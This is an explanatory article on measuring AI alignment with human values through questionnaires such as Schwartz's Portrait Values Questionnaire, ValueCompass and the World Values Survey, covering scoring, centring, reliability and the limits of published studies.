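# Comparing human value priorities with AI system outputs by survey: methods and reliability

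## How value surveys work and how a language model is made to answer one

A value survey is a questionnaire that measures how important broad goals such as security, fairness, success or independence are to a person. Psychologists and sociologists have long used these surveys to compare individuals, age groups and countries. More recently, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, which generate the text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini by repeatedly predicting the next word piece. The researchers compare the model's ratings with people's and treat the gap as a measure of alignment, meaning how closely an AI system's goals and values match those of the people it affects.

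Suppose a hospital plans to use an AI system to suggest which patients a nurse should see first. A survey item asks respondents to rate, from 1 (not important) to 6 (very important), how much it matters that the system treats all patients equally, follows the hospital's rules, and leaves the nurse free to decide. A nurse answers 6, 3 and 5. A language model receives the same text and answers 6, 5 and 4. Both rate equal treatment highest, but the nurse rates her freedom to decide above the rules, while the model does the opposite. Researchers give people and models the same questionnaire, as in the ValueCompass study, to find such differences. They hope that a difference in answers indicates a difference in what the system would do on the ward.

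*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, takes human values as the goal of alignment because instructions rarely capture everything the person giving them cares about, and people sometimes prefer things that harm them. For the same reason, the survey comparison is about values and not only about whether the system follows instructions. The review also notes that different groups hold different and sometimes contrasting values, so anyone reporting a survey result has to say whose values the model came close to.

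### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Many of these comparisons are based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found his theory in 34 articles, more than any other model of values in its preliminary searches. In *Universals in the content and structure of values*, Schwartz (1992) asked what values people hold, whether one list can cover them, whether they mean the same thing to different groups, and how they relate to one another.

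Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. An attitude concerns something particular, such as a tax or a political party, whereas a value such as honesty applies at work, at home and in sport. The paper derives ten values from three human requirements: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the need of people who live together to restrain impulses that would hurt others. A language model has no biological needs and no group whose survival it depends on, so the derivation gives no reason to expect the same ten values in a model, except that the model has learned from text by people who hold them.

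The table lists the ten values in their order around Schwartz's circle, where the last value is next to the first. The goals are shortened from the definitions in Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021). The right-hand column shows how the later version of the theory divides each value.

| Value | Central goal | Narrower values in the later version |
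|---|---|---|
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, nature, tolerance |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring, dependability |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules, interpersonal |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Societal, personal |
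| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought, action |

Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive, so one action can serve both. For example, someone who seeks success usually gains standing too, which serves both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict. A person pursuing personal success has less time for a friend who needs help, and a taste for novelty conflicts with keeping up old customs. Schwartz summarises the circle in two dimensions. One runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). The other runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to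 conservation (tradition, conformity, security). Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

The evidence for the circle comes from multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that maps the items, placing two close together when people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. Schwartz's 1992 study covered 20 countries. By his 2003 proposal he had 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents, and the same basic arrangement had appeared throughout. The distinctions between neighbouring values are less consistent than the circle as a whole. In the 2021 comparison, his first questionnaire separated all ten values in only 30% of the samples, though in 76% it separated at least eight and merged a neighbouring pair.

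The arrangement also predicts that if religious people rate tradition highly, they will rate the values next to it fairly highly and the values opposite it low. Among 200 Israelis, religiosity correlated at .48 with tradition, .17 with conformity and −.21 with hedonism, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

The values shade into one another, so the number of divisions is a matter of convenience. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch, Vecchione and colleagues, 2012) divided the circle into nineteen values and tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries. Two of the nineteen, humility and face (keeping up one's public image), lie on the borders between the larger groups and have no row of their own in the table. The finer division has held up fairly well since. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz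 and Cieciuch, 2021) measured 15 of the nineteen reliably in the vast majority of those groups, and *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent measurement of all nineteen in a sample of 9,590 people in China. The choice of four, ten or nineteen values matters when comparing a model with a population, because the two can agree on self-transcendence as a whole and still disagree on whether people or nature come first within it.

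### The questionnaires

Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 or 57 abstract terms, depending on the version, each with a short explanation in brackets. For example, social justice is explained as correcting injustice and caring for the weak. Respondents first pick their most and least important values from the list to use as anchors for rating the rest. They rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives, from 0 (not at all important) to 7 (of supreme importance), or give −1 if it is opposed to their values. The survey takes ten to twenty minutes, and people with little schooling find it hard.

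Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which never mentions values, to avoid that difficulty. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two. An item for self-direction, for example, describes a woman who enjoys coming up with new ideas and likes to do things in her own way. The respondent answers "How much like you is this person?" by ticking one of six labelled boxes, which run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Four of the boxes indicate some likeness, the weakest being "a little like me", and two indicate dissimilarity. Schwartz made the scale uneven because pretests had shown that people use the favourable side more, and he wanted finer distinctions there.

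The PVQ exists in versions of 40, 21 and 57 items. Schwartz proposed the 21-item version for the European Social Survey, which interviews national samples across Europe. The 57-item version, the PVQ-RR, measures the nineteen values. The numbering of the answer boxes varies between users. According to GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents the European version, 1 stands for "very much like me" and 6 for "not like me at all". Other studies, including most language-model studies that use the PVQ in its usual form, reverse this numbering. Anyone comparing human data from one source with model answers from another has to check the numbering first, because a missed reversal would make identical answers look like opposite ones.

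The World Values Survey is a separate international research programme that has interviewed national samples in successive waves since 1981, on religion, family, work, trust, politics and many other subjects. Researchers can compare its existing human answers with a model's. Some waves included a ten-item version of the PVQ, but most of the survey's questions ask for opinions on particular matters, and Schwartz has reservations about inferring values from opinions. His example is a four-item index by Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who led the survey for many years. The index classifies people as materialists or postmaterialists by the goals they choose for their country. Schwartz cites work by Clarke and others, who replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with the goal of creating jobs. The number of materialists changed substantially, and which wording produced more of them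 depended on whether inflation or unemployment was high at the time.

The same objection applies to scenario items such as the one about the hospital, because a rating reflects the respondent's opinion of hospitals as well as his or her values. Schwartz's own instruments leave out the setting for this reason, although he accepts that researchers can change the instructions to ask about work or family, and that a person's priorities in one setting may differ somewhat from the general ones. Adding a scenario therefore makes an item more relevant to a particular use of AI but less clearly a measure of a basic value.

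### Relative priorities and centring

Suppose that one respondent rates equality 6, freedom 5 and tradition 4, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2. On raw scores they disagree by two points on every item. Yet both put equality first, freedom second and tradition third, with a one-point step each time. Centring brings this out. It subtracts from each rating the respondent's own average over all items:

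- ratings 6, 5, 4: average 5, centred scores +1, 0, −1
- ratings 4, 3, 2: average 3, centred scores +1, 0, −1

The centred scores are identical, and so are the value priorities. A third respondent with ratings of 6, 4 and 2 has centred scores of +2, 0 and −2. The order is the same but the differences are larger, and centring leaves them so. (Standardising, which also divides by the spread of a respondent's ratings, would erase that difference.)

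Schwartz regards corrections such as centring as critical when researchers compare individuals or groups. Some people rate nearly everything as important and others keep to the middle of the scale, which he treats as a habit of answering. His more basic reason is that action involves trade-offs. Going to church favours tradition over hedonism, so predicting whether someone will go depends on how important tradition is to them relative to hedonism. Centring a language model's answers also removes any uniform leaning towards one end of the scale.

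Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that the average may be more than habit, since a person who rates most values highly may really be guided by values more than other people are, and a person with a low average may care little about any of them. Centring makes these two people look alike. It can also change a finding considerably. In a meta-analysis that Borg and Bardi cite, valuing power correlated at −.57 with agreeableness, the trait of being kind and cooperative, when the ratings were centred, but at only −.25 when they were raw. Centred ratings measure how important power is relative to a person's other values, while raw ratings measure how highly the person rates power outright. Schwartz's manual for the PVQ-RR, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies centring for some types of analysis and rules it out for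 others. A study of human and model values needs to state which of these it is measuring, and a claim about priorities calls for centred scores.

### Reliability, validity and invariance

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results. When Israeli students took the PVQ twice, two weeks apart, their answers correlated at .84 for power and .66 for self-direction. A reliable measurement can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high.

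Cronbach's alpha gauges a different kind of consistency, within a single sitting: whether people who score high on one item for a value also score high on the other items for it. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, in its standardised form,

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Alpha rises with the number of items as well as with how strongly they correlate. Two items that correlate at .4 give an alpha of .57, while four that correlate equally well give .73. In Schwartz's 2021 comparison, the average alpha for the ten values is .57 in the 21-item PVQ, .64 in the 40-item version and .77 in the PVQ-RR. Researchers often look for .7 or more. Schwartz defends the low alphas on the ground that he chose items to cover different sides of a value (wealth and authority both belong to power) rather than repeat one idea. This is a fair defence, but a score from two loosely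 related items is still rough. Alpha also depends on differences between respondents, so it cannot be computed if a model gives the same ratings every time.

An instrument is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. One check is to compare two instruments for the same thing. Schwartz gave both of his to Israeli students and found that scores for the same value correlated at between .44 (conformity) and .70 (stimulation), in each case more strongly than with any other value. Another check is to compare scores with behaviour, since people may claim values they don't act on. Students of economics and business rated power at 3.54 on average and humanities students at 2.66, which fits the idea that values influence the choice of a career, but the samples were small (47 and 36 students). Values are only one of many influences on human behaviour, and in a South African sample of 3,210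 people, none correlated with alcohol use at more than .18 in either direction.

Measurement invariance is the condition that items relate to the underlying trait in the same way in every group. In the usual statistical model,

rating = intercept + loading × trait

where the loading tells how strongly an item responds to the trait and the intercept is the rating it attracts when the trait is at zero. Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in each group. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences*, a study of a Dutch national sample, illustrates what scalar invariance secures: people with the same underlying satisfaction give the same ratings whatever their group. Suppose instead that two countries value security equally, with a trait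 level of 2 and a loading of 1, but that the intercept is 2 in one country and 3 in the other. The average ratings come out at 4 and 5, and a researcher reports a difference in values that does not exist.

According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, tests of the 21-item PVQ across the countries of the European Social Survey could separate only seven values and established metric but not scalar invariance for them. Comparisons of average ratings between countries may therefore not be meaningful. Comparing average ratings between people and a language model also requires scalar invariance, and people differ much more from a language model than from people in other countries.

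### From a prompt to a score

A person fills in the PVQ by ticking boxes, whereas a model receives a text prompt that must contain the instruction, the portrait and the possible answers, usually with an order to reply with only a number or letter. The researcher can send each item in a fresh conversation or the whole questionnaire at once. In a single conversation, the model predicts each answer from text that includes its earlier answers, which can make later ratings more consistent with earlier ones.

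The model then computes a score for every word piece in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. With *z* as the score of a word piece and *T* as a setting called temperature, the probability of piece *i* is

*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*(*i*) / *T*) / sum over all *j* of exp(*z*(*j*) / *T*)

At a temperature of 1, a model might give a probability of 20% to the rating 4, 50% to 5 and 30% to 6. Greedy decoding picks the most probable rating, so it returns 5 practically every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so a hundred runs produce about twenty 4s, fifty 5s and thirty 6s. A lower temperature concentrates the distribution on the most probable rating and a higher one spreads it more evenly, so the share of 5s rises to 66% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 42% at 2. A researcher who can see the probabilities can compute the weighted average directly, which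 here is 5.1.

Each of these scoring methods is defensible, but they keep different amounts of information. Greedy decoding returns 5 for this model, and it would also return 5 for a model that was split 51 to 49 between 5 and 2. An average of ten samples will typically miss the true 5.1 by about 0.2 in either direction, which matters when the differences between values are only a few tenths of a point. Researchers cannot always use the probabilities directly, because some companies do not release them. Using them also works poorly for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the probability of a 5 then depends on that reasoning. For these models, the researcher has to sample whole replies and count the answers.

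Many studies add a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as, say, a 45-year-old teacher from Poland. The ratings then reflect how well the model imitates such a teacher rather than how it answers by default. Even a good imitation doesn't show which values the model would act on without an assigned role.

A program then parses the reply, which means turning it into a number. A reply of "4" is easy to parse, but a model may instead write "On a scale from 1 to 6, I would choose 4", and a program that takes the first digit it finds will record a 1. The researcher also needs rules for replies that fall between two ratings or give a label without its number, and should set these rules before seeing the results.

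Refusals are harder to deal with because the PVQ assumes that the respondent is a person. One portrait describes a man who cares about his country's safety, but a language model has no country. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) gave the 40-item PVQ to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1, which newer systems have since replaced. On the item about wanting to impress others with one's success, DeepSeek R1 replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini 2.0 also disclaimed any personal desire to impress, but chose "a little like me" because its developers and users judge its performance. The two models described themselves similarly but differed in how they turned that description into a rating.

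Segerer found that DeepSeek rated power and achievement items lower than the other two models did. Segerer linked this to the collectivist culture of DeepSeek's Chinese training text, but acknowledged that it might instead come from the role its developers gave the model. The replies fit the role explanation at least as well. The estimate is also very imprecise. DeepSeek's odds of giving these items a higher rating were about an eighth of what its general tendency to rate low would predict, but the 95% interval runs from under a hundredth to nine tenths.

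Human respondents in the European Social Survey can answer "don't know", and the researcher can leave the item out. But if a model refuses mainly on one kind of item, the way the researcher treats refusals changes its whole profile. Suppose a model rates equality 6 and tradition 4 but declines to rate power. If the researcher leaves power blank, the model's average rating is 5 and tradition scores −1 relative to that average. If the researcher counts the refusal as a 1, the average drops to 3.67 and tradition scores +0.33.

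## The case for giving people and models the same questionnaire

Supporters of the shared questionnaire see refusals and unclear replies as ordinary problems of survey work. Their main argument is that using the same questionnaire makes the results for people and models easier to compare. Suppose a hospital interviewed its nurses about their priorities but judged a language model's priorities from transcripts of its chats. If the two profiles differed, nobody could tell whether the nurses and the model had different priorities or whether the difference came from the methods. Asking both the same questions, with the same answer options, rules out the second explanation.

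An established questionnaire also comes with human answers. Schwartz and Cieciuch collected PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions, so a researcher can compare a new model with these people by collecting just 57 short replies from it. Psychologists also know that people across societies tend to rank care for those close to them near the top and dominance over others near the bottom, so a model with the reverse order would be easy to notice.

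A shared questionnaire also gives developers specific findings to investigate, such as a model rating a particular value much lower than people in a particular country do. They can do little with a general complaint that the model is misaligned. A long list of values may also reveal a gap that nobody was looking for. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *ValueCompass*, complain that research and policy concentrate on a few values such as fairness, transparency and privacy.

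Some evidence suggests that such questionnaires pick up a stable pattern. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), several research teams found that models favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security and rate power and achievement low. That agreement is encouraging, but teams using similar questionnaires could share the same flaw.

The case for giving people and models the same questionnaire doesn't depend on models wanting anything, only on a model's ratings carrying information about the priorities in the text it produces for users.

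### How ValueCompass works

Shen and colleagues' Value Form opens with a short illustrated story about a person using an AI assistant, along with the name of the country the person is in. Respondents then rate how far they agree that AI assistants should align with each of 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey. Each value has a short explanation, such as "protect human's nation from enemies" for national security. The scale runs from −2 (strongly disagree) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly agree), and respondents can also choose "Irrelevant".

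This question asks what an AI assistant should do, whereas a PVQ item asks what the respondent is like. A model can answer it without pretending to have a country or a career, which avoids many of the refusals that the PVQ causes. But the survey then compares the public's opinions about AI assistants with the model's, and those opinions can differ from people's personal values. For example, someone who wants excitement in life may not want it in hospital software.

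Shen and colleagues chose four scenarios to cover small and large groups of people at low and high stakes:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Collaborative writing | Healthcare |
| Social | Educational supervision | Financial support for public sectors |

They combined the four scenarios with seven countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Germany, France, Canada and Australia), which makes 28 contexts. With 56 values in each context, there were 1,568 comparisons per model. They collected answers from 112 people through the recruitment platform Prolific, four for each combination of country and scenario. They discarded respondents who failed either of two attention checks.

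The five models were GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama-3-70B, Gemma-2-9B and a "distilled" version of DeepSeek-R1, meaning a smaller model (here a Llama) that developers trained on the larger model's outputs. Newer systems have since overtaken all five, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

Each model answered every item under eight prompts. Shen and colleagues wrote two versions each of the scenario, the value statement with its answer options, and the formatting requirements, then used every combination. One version of the value statement followed the Schwartz Value Survey and the other followed the portraits of the PVQ. The researchers averaged the eight ratings, leaving out missing ones, to reduce the effect of any one wording. They set a low temperature of 0.2. When they drew ten answers per prompt on part of the data, the variance stayed below 5%.

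### Rate, distance and ranking

Shen and colleagues convert all average ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. For ratings between −2 and 2, this means adding 2 and dividing by 4. They then calculate three measures.

The alignment distance is the gap between the model's score *l* and the human score *h* for value *k* in context *i*:

*D*(*i*, *k*) = |*l*(*i*, *k*) − *h*(*i*, *k*)|

If people average 1 on the original scale and the model averages −1, the converted scores are 0.75 and 0.25, and the distance is 0.5. The researchers calculate a country's distance by averaging the distances over its four scenarios. The alignment ranking sorts the 56 values in one context from the largest distance to the smallest, so a developer can see which values to examine first.

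For the alignment rate, the researchers reduce every score to "agree" or "disagree" and compute an F1 score, a measure of overlap common in machine learning. For any class of answers,

F1 = 2 × *both* / (2 × *both* + *model only* + *people only*)

where *both* is the number of values that the model and the people both put in the class, and the other two terms count the values that only one side puts there. An F1 of 1 means perfect overlap and 0 means none. The table gives the rates that Shen and colleagues report, with an added last column that averages the five models and the countries in order of that average.

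| Country | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Gemma-2-9B | o3-mini | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.543 | 0.612 | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.482 | 0.587 |
| Germany | 0.685 | 0.590 | 0.611 | 0.507 | 0.409 | 0.560 |
| Canada | 0.468 | 0.649 | 0.558 | 0.523 | 0.538 | 0.547 |
| Australia | 0.624 | 0.508 | 0.552 | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.510 |
| France | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.495 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.482 |
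| US | 0.504 | 0.451 | 0.351 | 0.403 | 0.367 | 0.415 |
| India | 0.255 | 0.303 | 0.345 | 0.304 | 0.235 | 0.288 |
| Average | 0.529 | 0.516 | 0.508 | 0.464 | 0.405 | 0.484 |

India has the lowest rate for every model. The United States comes second from the bottom, and o3-mini, an American model, does hardly better there (0.351) than in India (0.345), so India's low rate doesn't show that the models have absorbed Western values.

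Shen and colleagues put the most emphasis on national security, which people often endorsed and the models largely rejected. They also report large gaps on choosing one's own goals and, for DeepSeek, on preserving a person's public image. DeepSeek and the human respondents agreed that assistants should be capable and should achieve goals. The result on national security seems to conflict with the review's report that models lean towards security. The most likely reason is that the question was about a writing assistant. A model can rate safety highly in general and still answer that defending the nation is not a writing assistant's job.

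### What the alignment rate counts

Shen and colleagues describe alignment rates of around 0.5 as moderate, with much room for improvement. Whether that is fair depends on which answers the F1 score counts. They code "agree" as 0 and "disagree" as 1, and F1 is usually calculated for the class coded 1. They don't mention averaging over the two classes in their definition. If they followed that convention, the alignment rate measures how far people and models reject the same values.

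An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose people reject 6 of the 56 values and a model rejects 20, including 5 of the people's 6. Fifteen values are rejected by the model alone and one by the people alone, so

F1 = 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 15 + 1) = 10 / 26 = 0.38

Yet the two sides agree on 40 of the 56 values (71%), accepting 35 and rejecting 5. If the researcher calculated F1 for accepted values instead, the same answers would give 70 / 86, or 0.81.

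F1 is useful here because when people accept nearly every value, a model that accepts everything still gets a high percentage agreement. A model that accepted all 56 values would match the people in the example on 50 of them, or 89%, but its F1 for rejection would be 0 because it would miss all six values they reject.

However, the score depends heavily on how many values each side rejects. If the model in the example had rejected all six of the people's values among its 20, its F1 would have been only 12 / 26, or 0.46. If it had picked its 20 at random, it would have shared about two with the people and scored about 0.16. So 0.38 is far above chance and close to the best possible score for a model that rejects so many values. Shen and colleagues report that DeepSeek disagreed with more values than people did, so part of its moderate score may reflect a general tendency to disagree. The score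 also depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff between agreement and disagreement.

India's low rates could arise in the same way. If Indian respondents rejected only three values and a model rejected 20, the highest possible F1 would be 6 / 23, or 0.26, which is about what the models scored for India. Checking whether this happened would require data beyond the published rates, either the number of values each side rejected or ratings centred before the comparison. ValueCompass compares uncentred ratings, so its results reflect endorsement more than priorities.

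### Four people in each context

The human side of every comparison is the average of at most four people. Suppose that individual ratings in a given context have a standard deviation of one scale point, which is an ordinary amount of disagreement on a five-point scale. One point is 0.25 on the converted scale, so the standard error of the average, meaning its typical distance from the average of the whole population, is

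0.25 / √4 = 0.125

Shen and colleagues interpret distances around 0.1, observing that most of DeepSeek's distances from respondents in Germany are below 0.1, while those from respondents in India are often above it. A difference of that size is smaller than the standard error.

Sampling error also makes the distances too large on average. If a model's score equaled the true population average for every value, its distance from four randomly chosen people would still average about 0.10, assuming normally distributed errors. Averaging over a country's four scenarios does not remove this excess, because the formula drops the sign of each gap first, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. The excess also grows with disagreement among respondents. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would be about 0.15, so a country whose respondents disagreed more would look further from every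 model, even if the models matched its true averages.

The five low scores for India all compare a model with the same 16 Indian respondents, so they are not five separate confirmations. Many participants called values such as wealth, devoutness and an exciting life irrelevant to AI. If the researchers left those answers out, the average for a value could come from only two or three ratings.

The national security gap is harder to attribute to chance. If people typically answered "agree" and a model "disagree", the distance would be 0.5, or four standard errors. A gap that recurs across countries and scenarios also involves different respondents each time. Four people per context can reveal large, repeated gaps like this, but are too few to rank 56 values within one country and one scenario.

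### Whether both sides answered the same question

The case for a shared questionnaire depends on people and models getting the same questions. Shen and colleagues present the Value Form as the questionnaire for both, but the sample prompt in their appendix differs from it. The prompt includes the question "how strong do you agree or disagree with each value?" and an instruction for the model to suppose that it comes from the United States, "in the context of Politics", which is not one of the four scenarios. The options run from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), with no neutral or "Irrelevant" option.

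These fragments are examples, and the researchers may have used other wording in the actual runs. If they did use this wording, the human respondents said what an AI assistant should align with, while the models answered as an American stating their own values. The national security result would then mean that the models imitate citizens badly, and would be little evidence of how they would answer the question about assistants. The models would also have had to take a position on values that human respondents could dismiss as irrelevant. Publishing the complete prompts would show which wording was used.

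Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their 112 respondents may not represent the world's diversity, and that the study covers mainly Western cultures, only four scenarios and a single point in time. They also note that people may have given answers that make them look good, and that the method assumes a model can accurately report its values when prompted.

They add that Schwartz's theory may leave out values that matter for AI, and the participants' written comments support this. Asked what an assistant should uphold, 28 people wanted AI to remain subordinate to humans, 27 mentioned fairness and the reduction of bias, 19 trustworthiness, 10 accuracy and 7 privacy or security. The list of 56 values covers fairness through equality and social justice, and obedience is close to subordination, but the list has no item for accuracy or privacy.

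### Whether models reproduce the human structure of values

The same questionnaire can measure different things in people and in models. One check is whether a model's ratings relate to one another as people's do. If people who value power tend to care less about benevolence, but the model's ratings of the two values are unrelated, its "power" score is hard to interpret as we would a person's.

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, ran this check with the PVQ-RR on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. They gave each model all 57 items at once and repeated this 300 times per prompt, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Besides a basic prompt containing only the questionnaire's instructions, they used four prompts that described a respondent:

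- a title and surname
- an age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a short character sketch that the model itself had written
- a "value anchor", which told the model to answer as a person with one particular value, for example someone who obeys all rules and laws

Their human benchmark was the data of Schwartz and Cieciuch.

For the order of the values, Rozen and colleagues centred the ratings, averaged them and ranked the nineteen values. They compared the ranks with the human ones by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

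*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Many combinations of model and prompt had rank correlations above 0.8 with the human ranking, though GPT-4 with the basic prompt scored very low. A correlation this high still allows sizeable differences. GPT-4 with value anchors at a temperature of 0.7 has a correlation of 0.85, calculated from the published averages, yet it ranks care for nature fifth, compared with twelfth among people, and hedonism fourteenth, compared with ninth. All six models with value anchors also rated dominance lower than people did. After centring, the human average was −1.40, while the models' averages at a temperature of 0 ranged from −1.72 to −2.30.

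Here the shared questionnaire shows, as its supporters promise, that people's and models' priorities are broadly similar, and where they differ. The correlation alone is less impressive, because any respondent who ranks kindness first and power last already matches much of the human order.

The relations between values are a stricter test. Rozen and colleagues mapped each model's nineteen values by multidimensional scaling, rotated the map to fit the human circle as well as possible, and added up the remaining squared distances, so that zero would be a perfect fit. At a temperature of 0, the basic prompt gave totals of 0.42 to 0.92 for the five models with usable results. The value anchors gave totals of 0.10 to 0.23 for all six models. The other prompts fell between the two for most models, although names worked nearly as well as value anchors for one of the Gemma models. The value anchors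 still had an advantage for the two Llama models when the researchers presented the items one at a time.

With the basic prompt, a model tended either to give nearly the same answers on every run, which leaves no variation to correlate, or to give inconsistent answers to items measuring the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a language model cannot be treated as an individual with a coherent set of priorities. This is a serious qualification because a company that deploys a model without a persona cares most about the model's default answers.

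The researchers' next analysis shows why anchoring helps. When they told a model to hold one value, it also rated neighbouring values on the circle highly and opposite ones low, with ratings changing gradually in between. Given only that one value, the model filled in the others much as a person would. This is good evidence that the models had learned which human values go together, but weaker evidence about the models' own values, because the researchers spread their anchors over the whole circle and so built some of the human variety into the prompts.

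A later study, *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), also reports that models with value prompts reproduce the human pattern of correlations, so this ability is not limited to the models of 2024. The models matched the pattern better when the simulated population had a realistic mixture of values. Larger models and models with better benchmark results were not consistently closer to it.

### Models on a map of national cultures

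The World Values Survey lets researchers compare models with whole countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of the world's cultures that Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised. All five models are now outdated, but the method has been influential and is a good example of what a large body of human data can add.

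The map is based on ten questions about topics such as happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, abortion and respect for authority. Tao and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 393,536 sets of answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. This method finds the few combinations of answers that account for most of the differences between people. One axis of the map runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The map covers 107 countries and territories, after excluding countries with missing questions.

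Tao and colleagues asked the models the same ten questions at a temperature of 0 and told them to respond as "an average human being". They repeated the questions with nine rewordings of that phrase for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could do so. They then used the weights derived from the human data to place the models on the map and measured each model's straight-line distance to every country.

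GPT-4o was told to answer as an average human being, but its answers were much closer to Finland's (a distance of 0.20) than to Jordan's (4.10). The other models' answers were also closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from those of African and Islamic countries.

Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71% of countries. Jordan's distance dropped from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. This suggests that the persona prompt led the model to give an exaggerated picture of Finland.

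The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model can appear close to Finland on the map and still differ from Finns on much of what the ten questions cover. Tao and colleagues also caution that they prompted only in English and that survey answers may not predict what a model does in everyday use. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) has since repeated the exercise with other models and wordings.

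A model that perfectly matches a country's average may still suit few of its people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted World Values Survey respondents by their scores on Schwartz's ten values and found five broad types. About 24% of people belonged to a type with subdued scores on all ten values, and about 10% belonged to a type whose members rate stimulation, power and self-direction very highly. The mix of types differed between countries. A model near the national average may therefore fall between the types and not closely resemble any of them.

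### Comparing a model with one person

The same questionnaire can also test whether a model has understood a particular user. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted for about a month with a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The chatbot was instructed to behave like a curious friend, and its instructions did not mention values. Each participant also filled in the PVQ-RR. A language model then answered the same 57 items on the participant's behalf, using only the chats.

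Across the nineteen values, the model's scores correlated with people's own at about 0.58. They matched exactly in 30.1% of cases and came within one point in 63.6%. Two sets of random answers spread evenly over a six-point scale would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. Real answers are more clustered, so agreement by chance would be higher and the model's advantage over it smaller. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

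Some errors arose because the model treated subjects that participants hadn't mentioned as unimportant to them. One participant had rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. He began to doubt his own answer after reading the model's explanation. When participants were shown two unlabelled charts, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire, and five preferred the model's. One of the five said she had misread some of the survey questions.

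Another part of the study directly supports the use of value questionnaires. Yun and colleagues asked a model to answer open questions as each participant would, for example about the responsibilities of the wealthy. One version of the model used the participant's chats, and another used only the nineteen scores from the questionnaire. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing how the model had produced it. On the question about wealth, answers based on chats averaged 4.80, those based on the nineteen scores 4.85, and those based on random values 3.55. On questions that participants had written themselves, answers based on chats were rated somewhat higher than those based on the scores, at 4.83 against 4.62.

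Nineteen questionnaire scores were thus enough for a model to write answers that people largely recognised as their own. The researchers recruited a few young participants through their contacts, and the fairly high ratings for random values suggest that agreeable, general statements appeal to almost everyone. Still, the difference of about one point indicates that the questionnaire captured something about these people that carried over to questions it did not include. The study did not test whether a model's own PVQ scores would predict its answers in the same way.

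## The case that model scores mostly reflect the answer format

Critics of the shared questionnaire argue that a model's rating may depend more on the answer scale than on the question. Survey researchers see the same problem in people who agree with almost any statement. To detect it, they include statements that describe opposite ends of the same trait. If someone agrees both that they worry a lot and that they stay calm, their answers are weak evidence of how anxious they are.

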